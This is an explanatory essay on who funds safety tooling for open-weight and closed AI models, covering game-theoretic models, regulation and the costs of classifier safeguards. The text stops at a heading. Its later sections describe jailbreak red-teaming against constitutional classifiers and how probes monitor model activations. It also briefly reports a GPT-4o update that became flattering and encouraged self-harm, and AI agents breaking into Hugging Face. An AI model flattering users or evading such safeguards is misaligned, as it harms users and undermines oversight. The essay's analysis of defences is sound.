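# Who Pays for Safety Tools for Open-Weight and Closed AI Models

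## Why open and closed releases leave different people to pay for safety

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A model is open-weight if its developer, the organisation that trains it, publishes the weights for download, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers and lets outsiders use the model only through an app or a programming interface (an API).

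People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer publishes nothing else and attaches conditions of use. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

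Safety costs money whether a model is open or closed, because somebody has to test it, build filters, run them on every request and read the abuse reports. A closed developer can do most of this itself and charge for it. An open-weight developer gives up many of the means to do this work when it releases the weights, and arguably some of the motive.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on its website, and a customer asks which painkillers are safe to take with a blood thinner. The chain is the deployer because it built the assistant on somebody else's model.

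With a closed model, the pharmacy's application receives the question and can check it before passing it on. The question then reaches the developer's servers under the pharmacy's account, where the developer can check it again, often with a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as allowed or not. The main model's answer depends on the data the developer chose to train it on and on later training to refuse certain requests. Another check can then screen the answer. The developer can also monitor the whole account for signs of abuse and suspend it.

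A pharmacy that uses an open-weight model downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines or on machines rented from a hosting company, so the developer never sees the questions users ask. The weights reflect the developer's training choices. If the developer has also published a guard model, the pharmacy can run it, adjust it or ignore it.

| Where a safeguard can sit | Who controls it after a closed release | Who controls it after an open-weight release |
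|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, which can retrain and replace the model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Weights, including trained refusals | The developer | Whoever holds a copy |
| Input and output checks | The developer, with the deployer free to add more | The deployer or the host, if either runs any |
| Account monitoring | The developer | The host, if there is one |
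| The deployer's application | The deployer | The deployer |

An April 2025 update made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared. Developers also need traffic to pass through their servers if they are to ban users and learn from their misuse of a model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic says it banned and reported users whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons development, then used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

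Even a plain repair becomes somebody else's job. A closed developer can install a fix for every customer at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only where deployers choose to adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They conclude that open release moves the burden of managing risk downstream, to users and communities, and that monitoring and identity checks fall to hosting platforms and deployers. (Z.AI, a co-developer of the framework, publishes open-weight models itself, so it has a stake in where that burden lands.)

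A developer can keep some control over an open-weight model when it runs on a rented service. Kapoor and colleagues note that dedicated hosts know which models their customers are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. The host would have to cooperate, and would presumably want to settle who pays for the monitoring.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, divides those who work with open-weight models into model providers, adapters who modify models, hosting services and application developers. A closed developer often does several of these jobs itself. When separate firms with separate budgets do them, each can reasonably assume that another is handling safety.

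### Three kinds of safety tooling

"Safety tooling" covers the software, models, tests and data that people use to find, measure or reduce harm from an AI model. These products have quite different customers, and some have none.

The pharmacy wants **deployer protection** for its own sake, so that its assistant does not recommend a dangerous dose, reveal another customer's prescription or insult anyone. The pharmacy gets most of the benefit, and a supplier can refuse service to a business that does not pay, so companies can sell these tools much as they sell spam filters.

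Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users who want to do harm, and those users will not pay for them. The people they protect are mostly strangers who will never be customers. Economists call this kind of benefit a positive externality, because it reaches others without its producer being paid for it. Honest customers may even see the safeguards as a defect. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators found that the guardrails on leading closed models blocked their reverse engineering as a suspected attack. According to CBS News, they turned to open-weight models instead.

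A closed developer can impose misuse safeguards on every user and recover the cost in its prices. A deployer can do something similar on its own website, whichever type of model it uses, because visitors to the site cannot access the model's weights. But someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can easily switch off external filters, as Casper and colleagues observe, and researchers have yet to build safeguards inside the weights that reliably survive modification. Tse and colleagues still see value in shipping guard models with the weights. They give three reasons, two of which are really about protecting deployers: guard models prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give deployers something to build on.

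**Public evaluations** show outsiders what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. Regulators, prospective buyers, rival developers and journalists can all use the same result without using it up, and once it is published, it is hard to exclude readers who did not pay. These two properties make public evaluations a public good. An evaluator can instead sell a private test to the developer, but the developer may then decide whether anyone else learns the outcome.

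The owner of a guard model can sell access to it through a paid API, which makes it an ordinary product, or publish it for free download, which makes it a public good. The owner has no such choice about the reduction in harm to strangers, because no licence can restrict that benefit to paying customers.

Markets are usually expected to underfund benefits that nobody can charge for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply this prediction to societal resilience, meaning society's capacity to resist and recover from AI-related harm. Because the benefits are diffuse, each party has reason to invest too little, and developers bear only part of what the risks could cost. Most of the funding they list is small compared with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. It includes a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up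 to £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is much larger, but it also covers other causes. These figures don't establish how much funding would be right, and resilience is a broader category than safety tooling, but the incentive problem is the same.

### Why a company would give a tool away

Companies nevertheless give safety tools away, and altruism is not the only possible explanation. The programmer Joel Spolsky offered another in *Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 post on his blog Joel on Software, where he asked why large public companies were paying teams of programmers to write free software.

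Spolsky's answer was complements, which are products that people usually buy together, such as petrol and cars. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises, so cheaper flights to Miami increase demand for hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains when complements to its product become cheaper, and it may gain enough to pay to make them cheaper itself. In his reading, IBM funded open-source business software because it was selling consulting to the firms that used such software. Netscape gave away its browser to sell servers. Sun and Hewlett-Packard paid outside programmers to improve a free desktop for computers they hoped to sell.

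The evidence is a series of company stories, and Spolsky half withdraws one of them, conceding that Netscape's managers probably had no such plan. But his qualification that price means total cost, including the time it takes to set a product up and retrain staff, carries over well to AI. An open-weight model is free to download, yet a pharmacy that wants to use it must still find or build its own checks. A free guard model lowers that cost, which makes the model and whatever the developer sells alongside it more attractive.

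Sun Microsystems made its money from hardware, but it promoted Java, a system for writing programs that would run on any manufacturer's machine. To the extent that Java succeeded, it made Sun's hardware easier to replace. Similarly, a developer that pays for a guard model that works equally well with every competitor's AI could make its own AI easier to replace.

### When giving it away pays

The reasoning reduces to one inequality. A developer that cares only about its own accounts pays for a free tool when

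C < (m × ΔS) + L

where C is the cost of building and maintaining the tool, ΔS is the extra sales of the developer's paid product that the tool brings in, m is the profit margin on those sales, and L is the losses the developer avoids, such as lawsuits, fines and customers who leave after a scandal. Economists have built fuller models in which developers and deployers each choose how much to spend on safety, but most of the funding arrangements in this field turn on these four quantities.

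The developer's calculation does not include E, the harm that strangers avoid because of the tool. The tool is worth building for society whenever its cost, C, is less than (m × ΔS) + L + E, but no profit-seeking developer will fund it alone if C is more than (m × ΔS) + L.

A hypothetical company called Alder publishes an open-weight model and makes its money by hosting that model for customers. Providing a free guard model would cost Alder $10 million a year. Alder expects the tool to bring in $30 million of extra hosting sales, which at a 40 per cent margin is $12 million in profit, and to save it $1 million in losses. The expected return of $13 million exceeds the cost, so Alder builds the tool.

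The result can change if a rival, Birch, hosts the same published weights and its customers also use Alder's guard model. Their use alone doesn't hurt Alder, because an extra copy costs it almost nothing. Alder's return stays the same if Birch's customers would never have bought from Alder. But if Birch charges a little less and wins half of the new business, Alder's extra sales drop to $15 million, its margin on them to $6 million, and its total return to $7 million, so it cancels the project. Birch would have gained $6 million at the same margin, which is too little for it to build the tool either.

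Together, the two companies would have earned $13 million from a tool that costs $10 million. If the tool would also have spared the public $20 million of harm, then $33 million of benefit is lost because nobody paid the $10 million. The companies could pay $5 million each, which would leave Alder $2 million ahead and Birch $1 million ahead. That is plausible with two companies, since each knows that the tool won't be built if it refuses, but with twenty, each can hope that the others will cover its share. Alternatively, Alder could restrict the tool to its own hosting customers and win back the lost sales, but Birch's users would go without it.

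A closed developer faces the same inequality, but the numbers give it more reason to pay for safety. Its filters run on its own servers, so a rival's customers cannot use them. L is probably also larger, because when something goes wrong on a closed service, there is little doubt about whose service it was.

### Who answers for the harm

Considerable doubt about who is responsible for the safety of open-weight models keeps L small. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that both developers and users generally brought product-safety expectations to closed models, but that for open ones the division of responsibility was "unclear and lacks established norms". They asked open developers to state which safety practices they had carried out and which they were leaving to others, and asked businesses adopting the models to check, and to negotiate for what was missing. They also opposed making the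 developer responsible for everything downstream, because an open developer has little ability to monitor or prohibit what others do with its model and would find such a duty very hard to meet.

Two years on, it is still not settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, according to Tse and colleagues. They report one partial answer from the EU, where a business that significantly alters a model's capabilities or systemic risk takes on the legal role of provider. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards, the information sheets developers post with their weights, can convey facts but cannot allocate duties between the developer and those who build on its work. It proposes supplementing model cards with standard use policies and purpose-written licences.

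Legislators can raise L directly. The EU's revised product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it applies in full when a company distributes an open-weight model as part of a commercial offering. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that this would give cloud providers, hosts and fine-tuning companies a financial reason to invest in safeguards. Nobody has yet measured this predicted effect. It would also be uneven, because a volunteer group that posts weights for free could stay exempt while a cloud company selling access to the same weights could not.

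## What economic models predict about safety spending

The Alder example treated deployers as customers who either use a free guard model or go without one. In practice, deployers can also pay for their own safety work, and how much they spend depends on how safe the model is when they receive it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several competing deployers, each choosing how much to spend while anticipating what the others will do. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on what any company spends, but it is useful for understanding the direction of the incentives and the assumptions behind each conclusion.

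### A game in four steps

Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use the same AI model to answer customers. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The developer can do that training before anyone uses the model, or each agency can train the model further on its own data.

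The decisions come in this order:

1. The developer chooses an amount of safety training, n.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer chooses an amount of further safety training, k.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Both n and k count training examples. Each deployer ends up with an effective safety level of

k + n^ρ

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the developer's general training carries over to a particular business. If ρ is ½, then 100 of the developer's examples do as much for a travel agency as 10 of the agency's own. That looks like poor value, except that every agency using the model benefits from the same 100 examples. The model also has some safety before anybody pays for more. Tsoy counts this baseline as n = 1, so the developer's bill covers only n − 1.

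### What each side spends

A deployer's accident costs fall as its effective safety rises, but each additional example helps less than the one before. The deployer therefore keeps training until one more example would cost as much as the accidents it prevents. If k_m is the safety level at which that happens, the deployer's rule is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

In other words, the deployer has a target, counts the developer's contribution towards it and pays for the rest. If the developer has already reached the target, the deployer spends nothing. The target itself is

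k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is what accidents cost per sale at baseline safety, β is how quickly training reduces them, A is how strongly the deployer's profit responds to its costs, and λ is the price of one training example. Costlier accidents raise the target, and so does cheaper training.

Competition can raise or lower the safety target. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals. Winning those customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. Tsoy finds that deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But competition also reduces profits, and in a market of fixed size, adding rivals lowers the target.

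The developer in this model loses nothing when an accident happens, because Tsoy assumes that the whole cost lands on the deployer. That probably understates a closed developer's incentives, since it has a reputation of its own to protect. It gains from safety only because deployers will pay a higher fee for a model that saves them money. With a flat subscription fee, its rule is

n* = max(1, min(n_s, n_b))

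n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

Here m is the number of deployers (in the inequality for Alder it was a profit margin), φ is the developer's bargaining power, and λ_p is what the developer pays for a training example. While deployers are still adding safety training of their own, the developer chooses n_s. Its training replaces some of theirs, so the value of that training depends on λ, the price they would have paid. Once deployers stop, the developer chooses n_b, which depends on b because its training now prevents accidents that nobody else would have prevented.

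Both formulas contain m because a single round of developer training serves every deployer. Both also contain φ, which is the source of the underinvestment. If φ is ½, a developer whose training saves its deployers $10 million can raise its fees by only $5 million, so it will turn down a training run that costs $6 million. This happens because the developer has already spent the money when fee negotiations start, so deployers can bargain as though the training had cost nothing. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The deployers would be better off as a group if they paid the developer to do more, but they negotiate one at a time.

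Tsoy claims only that the developer may underinvest, because rivalry between deployers pushes the developer to spend more. Each deployer will pay for an advantage over its competitors, even though much of that advantage disappears when they all use the same model. In a very competitive market, this can push the developer's spending above the level that maximises industry profit.

The developer also does less training when it charges per token than when it charges a subscription. A per-token fee (a token is the small unit of text in which developers usually meter use) makes each sale more expensive for the deployer, which then sells less, so the developer recovers a smaller share of the value of its training.

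### What changes when the weights are free

Tsoy makes two points about open-weight models in a short appendix. The first is that deployers who stay with a closed model can negotiate a lower fee if they could switch to an open-weight one. The closed developer's best level of safety training stays the same, because an extra training example still saves deployers as much as before.

The second point is about deployers who actually use the open-weight model. They start from baseline safety and build up to their own target, so their effective safety is

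max(k_m, 1)

Deployers of an open-weight model share no investment from the developer. Tsoy describes the safety level of open-weight models as generally lower than that of closed ones. By the paper's formulas, though, the two levels are equal whenever deployers would have topped a closed model up to k_m. Open-weight safety is lower only if the closed developer would have gone beyond k_m by itself.

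Tsoy assumes that the open-weight model gets no safety training beyond the baseline of n = 1, and does not model a developer deciding how much to give it. This assumption fits the rest of the economic model, in which access fees are the developer's only income, because a developer that charges no fee would earn nothing from safety training. But real open-weight developers often do train their models to refuse harmful requests, so either they have some other reason to pay for that training or the economic model leaves out part of their income.

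### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose β = 1 and ρ = ½, a training example costs 1 for everyone, and the developer charges subscription fees and has bargaining power of ½. With bA/λ held at 100, the deployers' target is k_m = √100 = 10.

The closed developer chooses the smaller of n_s and n_b. With 10 deployers, n_s is (10 × ½ × ½)² = 6.25 and n_b is about 39.7, so the developer chooses 6.25 and pays 5.25. Its training is worth √6.25 = 2.5 to each deployer, and each deployer adds the remaining 7.5 to reach the target of 10. With 100 deployers, n_s rises to 625 and n_b to about 184, so the developer chooses 184. Its training is then worth about 13.6 to each deployer, which is above the target, so the deployers do no training.

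| | Developer's n | Each deployer's k | Effective safety | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deployers, closed model | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 80.25 |
| 10 deployers, open-weight model | 1 (baseline) | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 deployers, closed model | about 184 | 0 | about 13.6 | about 183 |
| 100 deployers, open-weight model | 1 (baseline) | 9 | 10 | 900 |

With 10 deployers, opening the weights leaves safety unchanged and raises spending by about 12 per cent. With 100, the open-weight deployers spend almost five times as much and get less safety, because each repeats work that a closed developer would do once. The change comes at 40 deployers, where the closed developer alone reaches the safety target of 10. With four or fewer, a closed developer adds nothing to the baseline, and the two kinds of release give the same result.

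These results depend partly on holding bA/λ at 100, which assumes that the market grows as deployers join it, so that each has about as much at stake as before. If the same customers are instead spread over 100 deployers whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), bA/λ drops to about 13.5 and the target to 3.7. Effective safety is then about 7.0 with the closed model, at a cost of 48, and 3.7 with the open-weight one, at a cost of 268. Both are less safe than in the table, but the closed model is still the safer of the two.

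In this example, with 10 deployers, the cheapest way to reach a safety level of 10 is for the developer to choose n = 25 and each deployer to add 5, at a total cost of 74. The closed developer underinvests by choosing n = 6.25, which raises the total cost to 80.25. Customers get the same level of safety because the deployers make up the shortfall at greater expense.

In this model, a closed developer can survive purely by selling shared safety work, even if the 10 deployers have a free model that is identical except for its safety training. The free model would cost each deployer 19, made up of 9 for training and 10 in accident costs, while the closed one would cost each 17.5 before the fee. The developer can charge each deployer half of the 1.5 difference, which brings in 7.5 in total and leaves 2.25 after it pays for the training.

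Safety training is still useful to everyone who downloads a model when its weights are published. If somebody paid 24 to bring the open-weight model to n = 25, each of the 10 deployers would need to add only 5 instead of 9, and together they would save 40. But no deployer would start this alone, because the first shared example costs 1 and saves that deployer only about 0.5. Without an access fee, the developer has no way to collect a share of the 40.

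These results concern deployer protection. Tsoy confines the analysis to lower-impact errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. The paper mentions refusing to help with misconduct as something training can improve, but every user in its economic model reaches the AI through a deployer that pays for accidents. The model excludes people who download the weights in order to misuse them, so the equal safety levels in the first two rows of the table are not evidence of protection against misuse.

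Harm to strangers is mostly missing too. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds company profits to what customers gain from their purchases, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to those customers. An appendix adds this harm to the measure, but including it does not always justify more safety spending. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of them, which leads to more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. If training can prevent most of the harm, more safety spending is justified.

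### Standards, fines and subsidies

A regulator could require every deployer's finished product to reach a minimum level of safety. In the example, any minimum up to 10 changes nothing, because deployers already reach that level. With 10 deployers on a closed model, a minimum of 15 makes each deployer raise its own training from 7.5 to 12.5, while the developer stays at 6.25. With 100 deployers, the closed developer does the extra training itself, raising n from 184 to 225 at a total cost of 224. With an open-weight model, each of the 100 deployers must add 14, at a total cost of 1,400. The same rule therefore costs much more to meet in a large open-weight market, unless somebody supplies the shared training.

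The regulator could set the minimum for the developer instead. If it required n = 25 from a closed developer with 10 deployers, the deployers would cut their own training from 7.5 to 5, and safety would not change. The rule would still be worthwhile because it would reduce the total cost from 80.25 to 74. Tsoy shows that this holds generally for moderate rules on the developer, as long as deployers do some training themselves. A rule that is too strict can drive the developer out of the market. An open-weight developer without fee income would leave first, since it would pay for every additional example and earn nothing in return.

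Larger fines for accidents raise b. In the 10-deployer case, doubling b raises the target from 10 to about 14.1. The closed developer does not respond, because n_s does not depend on b, so the deployers provide the whole increase. With 100 deployers, where the developer provides all the safety, the same fines raise safety from 13.6 to about 17.1.

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable, which bears on the argument about L, the losses a developer avoids by paying for safety. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from deployers to a closed developer, neither side changes its safety spending, because the developer adds the expected cost to its fees. Adding new liability directly raises safety spending, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which leaves less to spend. Safety spending rises overall if training can prevent most of the accidents in question.

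The proof that shifting liability changes nothing depends on the developer charging a fee that it can raise. A developer that gives its weights away cannot pass the cost on, so liability would burden it much more. It might respond by making the model safer or by no longer publishing it, and Tsoy's economic model does not show which.

Subsidies increase safety without cutting profits if they go to the right party. While deployers are still adding their own safety training, paying for part of it raises the final level of safety, whereas a subsidy to the developer replaces some of the deployers' work. Once deployers stop adding training, only a subsidy to the developer helps. Even a correctly directed subsidy causes some crowding out. In the 10-deployer example, halving the deployers' training costs raises the target to about 14.1, but the closed developer cuts its own contribution, n, from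 6.25 to about 1.6 because that contribution now saves its customers less money. An open-weight model has no developer contribution to crowd out.

All these predictions assume that audits catch every shortfall and that fines are large enough to deter shortfalls, which would be hard for any actual audit law to achieve.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) conclude that a low minimum standard applied only to deployers can leave the final product less safe than no standard would.

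In the simplest version of these economic models, one developer and one deployer first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the AI model to some level of safety, and the deployer raises that level further. Revenue is proportional to the final safety level. Each side's cost grows with the square of its own improvement, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. If the revenue is split evenly and every other constant is 1, each side raises safety by 0.25, for a final level of 0.50, and earns about 0.19 after costs.

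Suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the two were already achieving. The developer can stop contributing, because the deployer must then reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and it stays because it can still make a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both sides a share, some weak standard will lower safety.

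Tsoy does not observe this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs, its lack of direct competition between deployers, and its incomplete account of fee bargaining. The models' formulas also differ in how deployers respond to the developer's contribution. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds a fixed improvement to whatever it receives. If the developer cuts its contribution by 0.1, the finished product is 0.1 less safe and the developer loses revenue, which discourages the cut. A minimum standard removes this deterrent by forcing the deployer to make up the difference. Tsoy's deployers make up the difference even without a standard because they aim for k_m, so a minimum below k_m doesn't change their behavior or give the developer a new opportunity to contribute less.

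Neither paper has evidence on which kind of deployer is more common, though presumably both exist. A pharmacy that keeps working on its assistant until it passes a fixed set of tests behaves like Tsoy's deployers, and one that spends the same safety budget whatever model it buys is closer to Laufer and colleagues'. Either way, the backfiring effect is mainly a problem for closed models, because it requires a developer that contributes to safety in return for a share of the revenue and can stop. A developer that takes no share contributes nothing in this economic model, so a weak rule on deployers cannot make it contribute less.

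Laufer and colleagues also have a more encouraging result. If the developer must meet a safety standard of 0.5 and the deployer must meet one of 1.0, the final product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each side earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. Both would like to make this deal privately, but neither could trust the other's promise, because each would do better by cutting its own effort after the other had committed. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, provided it also binds their business partners.

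### Why a developer would choose to open its model

Tsoy takes the type of release as given. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a decision that brings in money. The developer charges for access to its model and publishes material that makes the model cheaper for a deployer to adapt, much as Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and sells hosting for them. More openness attracts more use now, but when a rival appears later, the deployer can reuse some of the published material to switch.

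The developer's choice of openness and fee depends on how much the deployer learns from working with its model that would not carry over to a rival's. If that learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the deployer anyway, so it opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. If the learning is somewhat stronger, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If it is stronger still, the deployer's experience keeps it from switching, so the developer can cut the fee and open the model up again, though not completely.

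Public policy can change these incentives. If a law requires full openness, a developer that was charging a low fee to build a lasting relationship may lose its reason to do so and raise the fee. Deployers may then do less adaptation, even though the model is easier to adapt. A subsidy for using the model can also lead the developer to disclose less and raise its fee by more than the subsidy. Xu and colleagues do not model safety itself, so their findings apply to it only to the extent that a deployer's safety work is part of its general work of adapting a model. That seems plausible for a pharmacy's checks and much less so for defences against misuse.

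Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, assume that a developer can charge less for a more open model but gains indirect rewards such as reputation. Developers of strong models tend to keep them closed because licensing pays better. The cost of an open release rises with the model's performance, and Qiu and colleagues include the cost of managing safety risks but not the harm itself. Under these assumptions, an open-weight developer would face the highest safety costs for its strongest models, which it also has the most reason to keep closed.

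None of these papers includes the complement condition from the Alder example, in which the developer has a second product whose sales would grow if its free model became safer. In the worked example, a closed developer with bargaining power of ½ collects 50 cents of every dollar that its training saves deployers, so it chooses n = 6.25. An open-weight developer that made an extra 50 cents of profit on another product for every dollar it saved deployers would also choose 6.25, without charging anyone for the model.

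## Closed developers: safeguards paid for from usage fees

A closed developer can recover the cost of safety without selling a second product, because its customers already pay to use the model. If checking a request costs a hundredth of a cent, the developer can include that in the price, along with the cost of chips and electricity.

Fees do not always cover a developer's costs, however. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and had operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors therefore paid for much of what the company did that year, presumably including its safety work. Revenue has since grown quickly, reaching $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the share-sale prospectus cited in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*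 (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable because of its operating income in the second quarter.

### One request through the safeguards

Suppose a visitor to the pharmacy's website asks its assistant, built on a closed model, how to make a nerve agent. The model should refuse because the developer trained it to. OpenAI now teaches its reasoning models its safety policies so they can work out whether a request breaks one. Most of the cost of that training comes before launch, and a refusal costs no more to generate than any other short answer.

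Trained refusals work poorly against jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested new jailbreaks on Claude, which refused only 14 per cent of them. Adding classifiers raised the refusal rate above 95 per cent.

Anthropic's design uses two guard models. One checks the user's question, and the other scores Claude's answer token by token and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution" in the paper's title). Permitted topics include explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new training data.

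OpenAI runs its cheapest checks first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers flag content on sensitive subjects such as biology or self-harm. A slower internal model called Safety Reasoner then compares the flagged material with a written policy. This sometimes happens in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if the model finds something unsafe. Safety Reasoner checks images and Sora 2 videos in stages as the system generates them.

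After these steps, the developer can review the whole account. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* recounts the case from the prospectus, in which Anthropic also warned that its ability to verify customers depends on how they reach the model. Verification is difficult in the pharmacy's case because Anthropic knows the pharmacy but not the visitor. Suspending the account would also cut off every honest customer of a business that pays its bills.

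### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI's best-known figure comes from October 2025, when it wrote that the share of "total compute devoted to safety reasoning has ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. This is a maximum, not an average. OpenAI did not name the launches or define total compute, so it is unclear whether the total includes training. The figure also seems to cover only Safety Reasoner, which would leave out the smaller classifiers, refusal training and staff. The share may fall soon after a product launches, because OpenAI often starts with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

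Anthropic has published more about its 2025 classifiers, which added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to answer requests and raised the share of ordinary Claude.ai traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. If OpenAI's "total compute" means all the computing used to answer requests, the two companies' figures are closer than they look, because Anthropic's extra 23.7 per cent is about 19 per cent of the total including the classifiers.

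The 2025 paper's most impressive security result comes from a prototype of the system. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 for success, and estimated that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of them got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused far more legitimate requests than the later version, which had the 23.7 per cent overhead. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version's resistance with automated attacks.

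A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a much cheaper successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They compared four designs and counted an attack as a serious breach if it got more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Customer queries refused |
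|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on question and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees question and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier first, a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 per cent in the last row is a share of what the older classifiers cost, not of what Claude costs to run. If the older classifiers still added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running Claude, the new system would add about 0.8 per cent. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured the two percentages on different generations of its models.

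The improvement in refusals is probably smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 2025 paper's 0.38 per cent, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent. The design in the third row refused less than the final one.

Screening everything with a small classifier first, along with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, cut the cost to 27.8 per cent of the older design's. Replacing that small classifier with a probe then cut the cost by a further factor of about eight. The probe is a simple formula that scores how harmful an exchange looks, using the internal values, called activations, that Claude computes while generating an answer. It therefore reuses computing that the customer's request needed anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open-weight Gemma models,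 a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. Only the roughly 5.5 per cent of traffic that the probe flags goes on to a full classifier.

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic has that access for Claude, but an outside company that sells guardrails to Claude's customers does not, so it has to use the more expensive kind of check. A pharmacy running an open-weight model could use a probe because it has the weights, but somebody would still have to pay for the training data and for people to attack the resulting safeguard. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking its final system, and Anthropic can spread the cost of that work over all its customers.

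In an invented example, a request costs one cent to answer, and the pharmacy's visitors send a million harmless requests, which cost $10,000. The 2025 classifiers would add $2,370 to that, and their successor about $83. At the published rates, the older system would wrongly refuse up to 3,800 of the requests and the newer one up to 500. If each refused visitor phones the pharmacy instead and takes up 50 cents of staff time, the refusals cost up to $1,900 with the older system and $250 with the newer one. With the newer system, wrong refusals could therefore cost more than the added computing. The pharmacy might also have more wrong refusals than average, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

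No audited total of either company's safety spending appears to be public. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), a Reuters report based on a review of the draft prospectus, found that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" without disclosing what it spends on safety research. The closest available figure covers one week in July 2026, when about 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12 per cent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic described both figures as conservative estimates and said that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

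Those shares cover only research and development, so they presumably leave out the classifiers that run on customers' requests. The public accounts also don't allow anyone to convert the shares into dollars. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, but that includes both training its models and running them for customers.

### What the developer gets for the money

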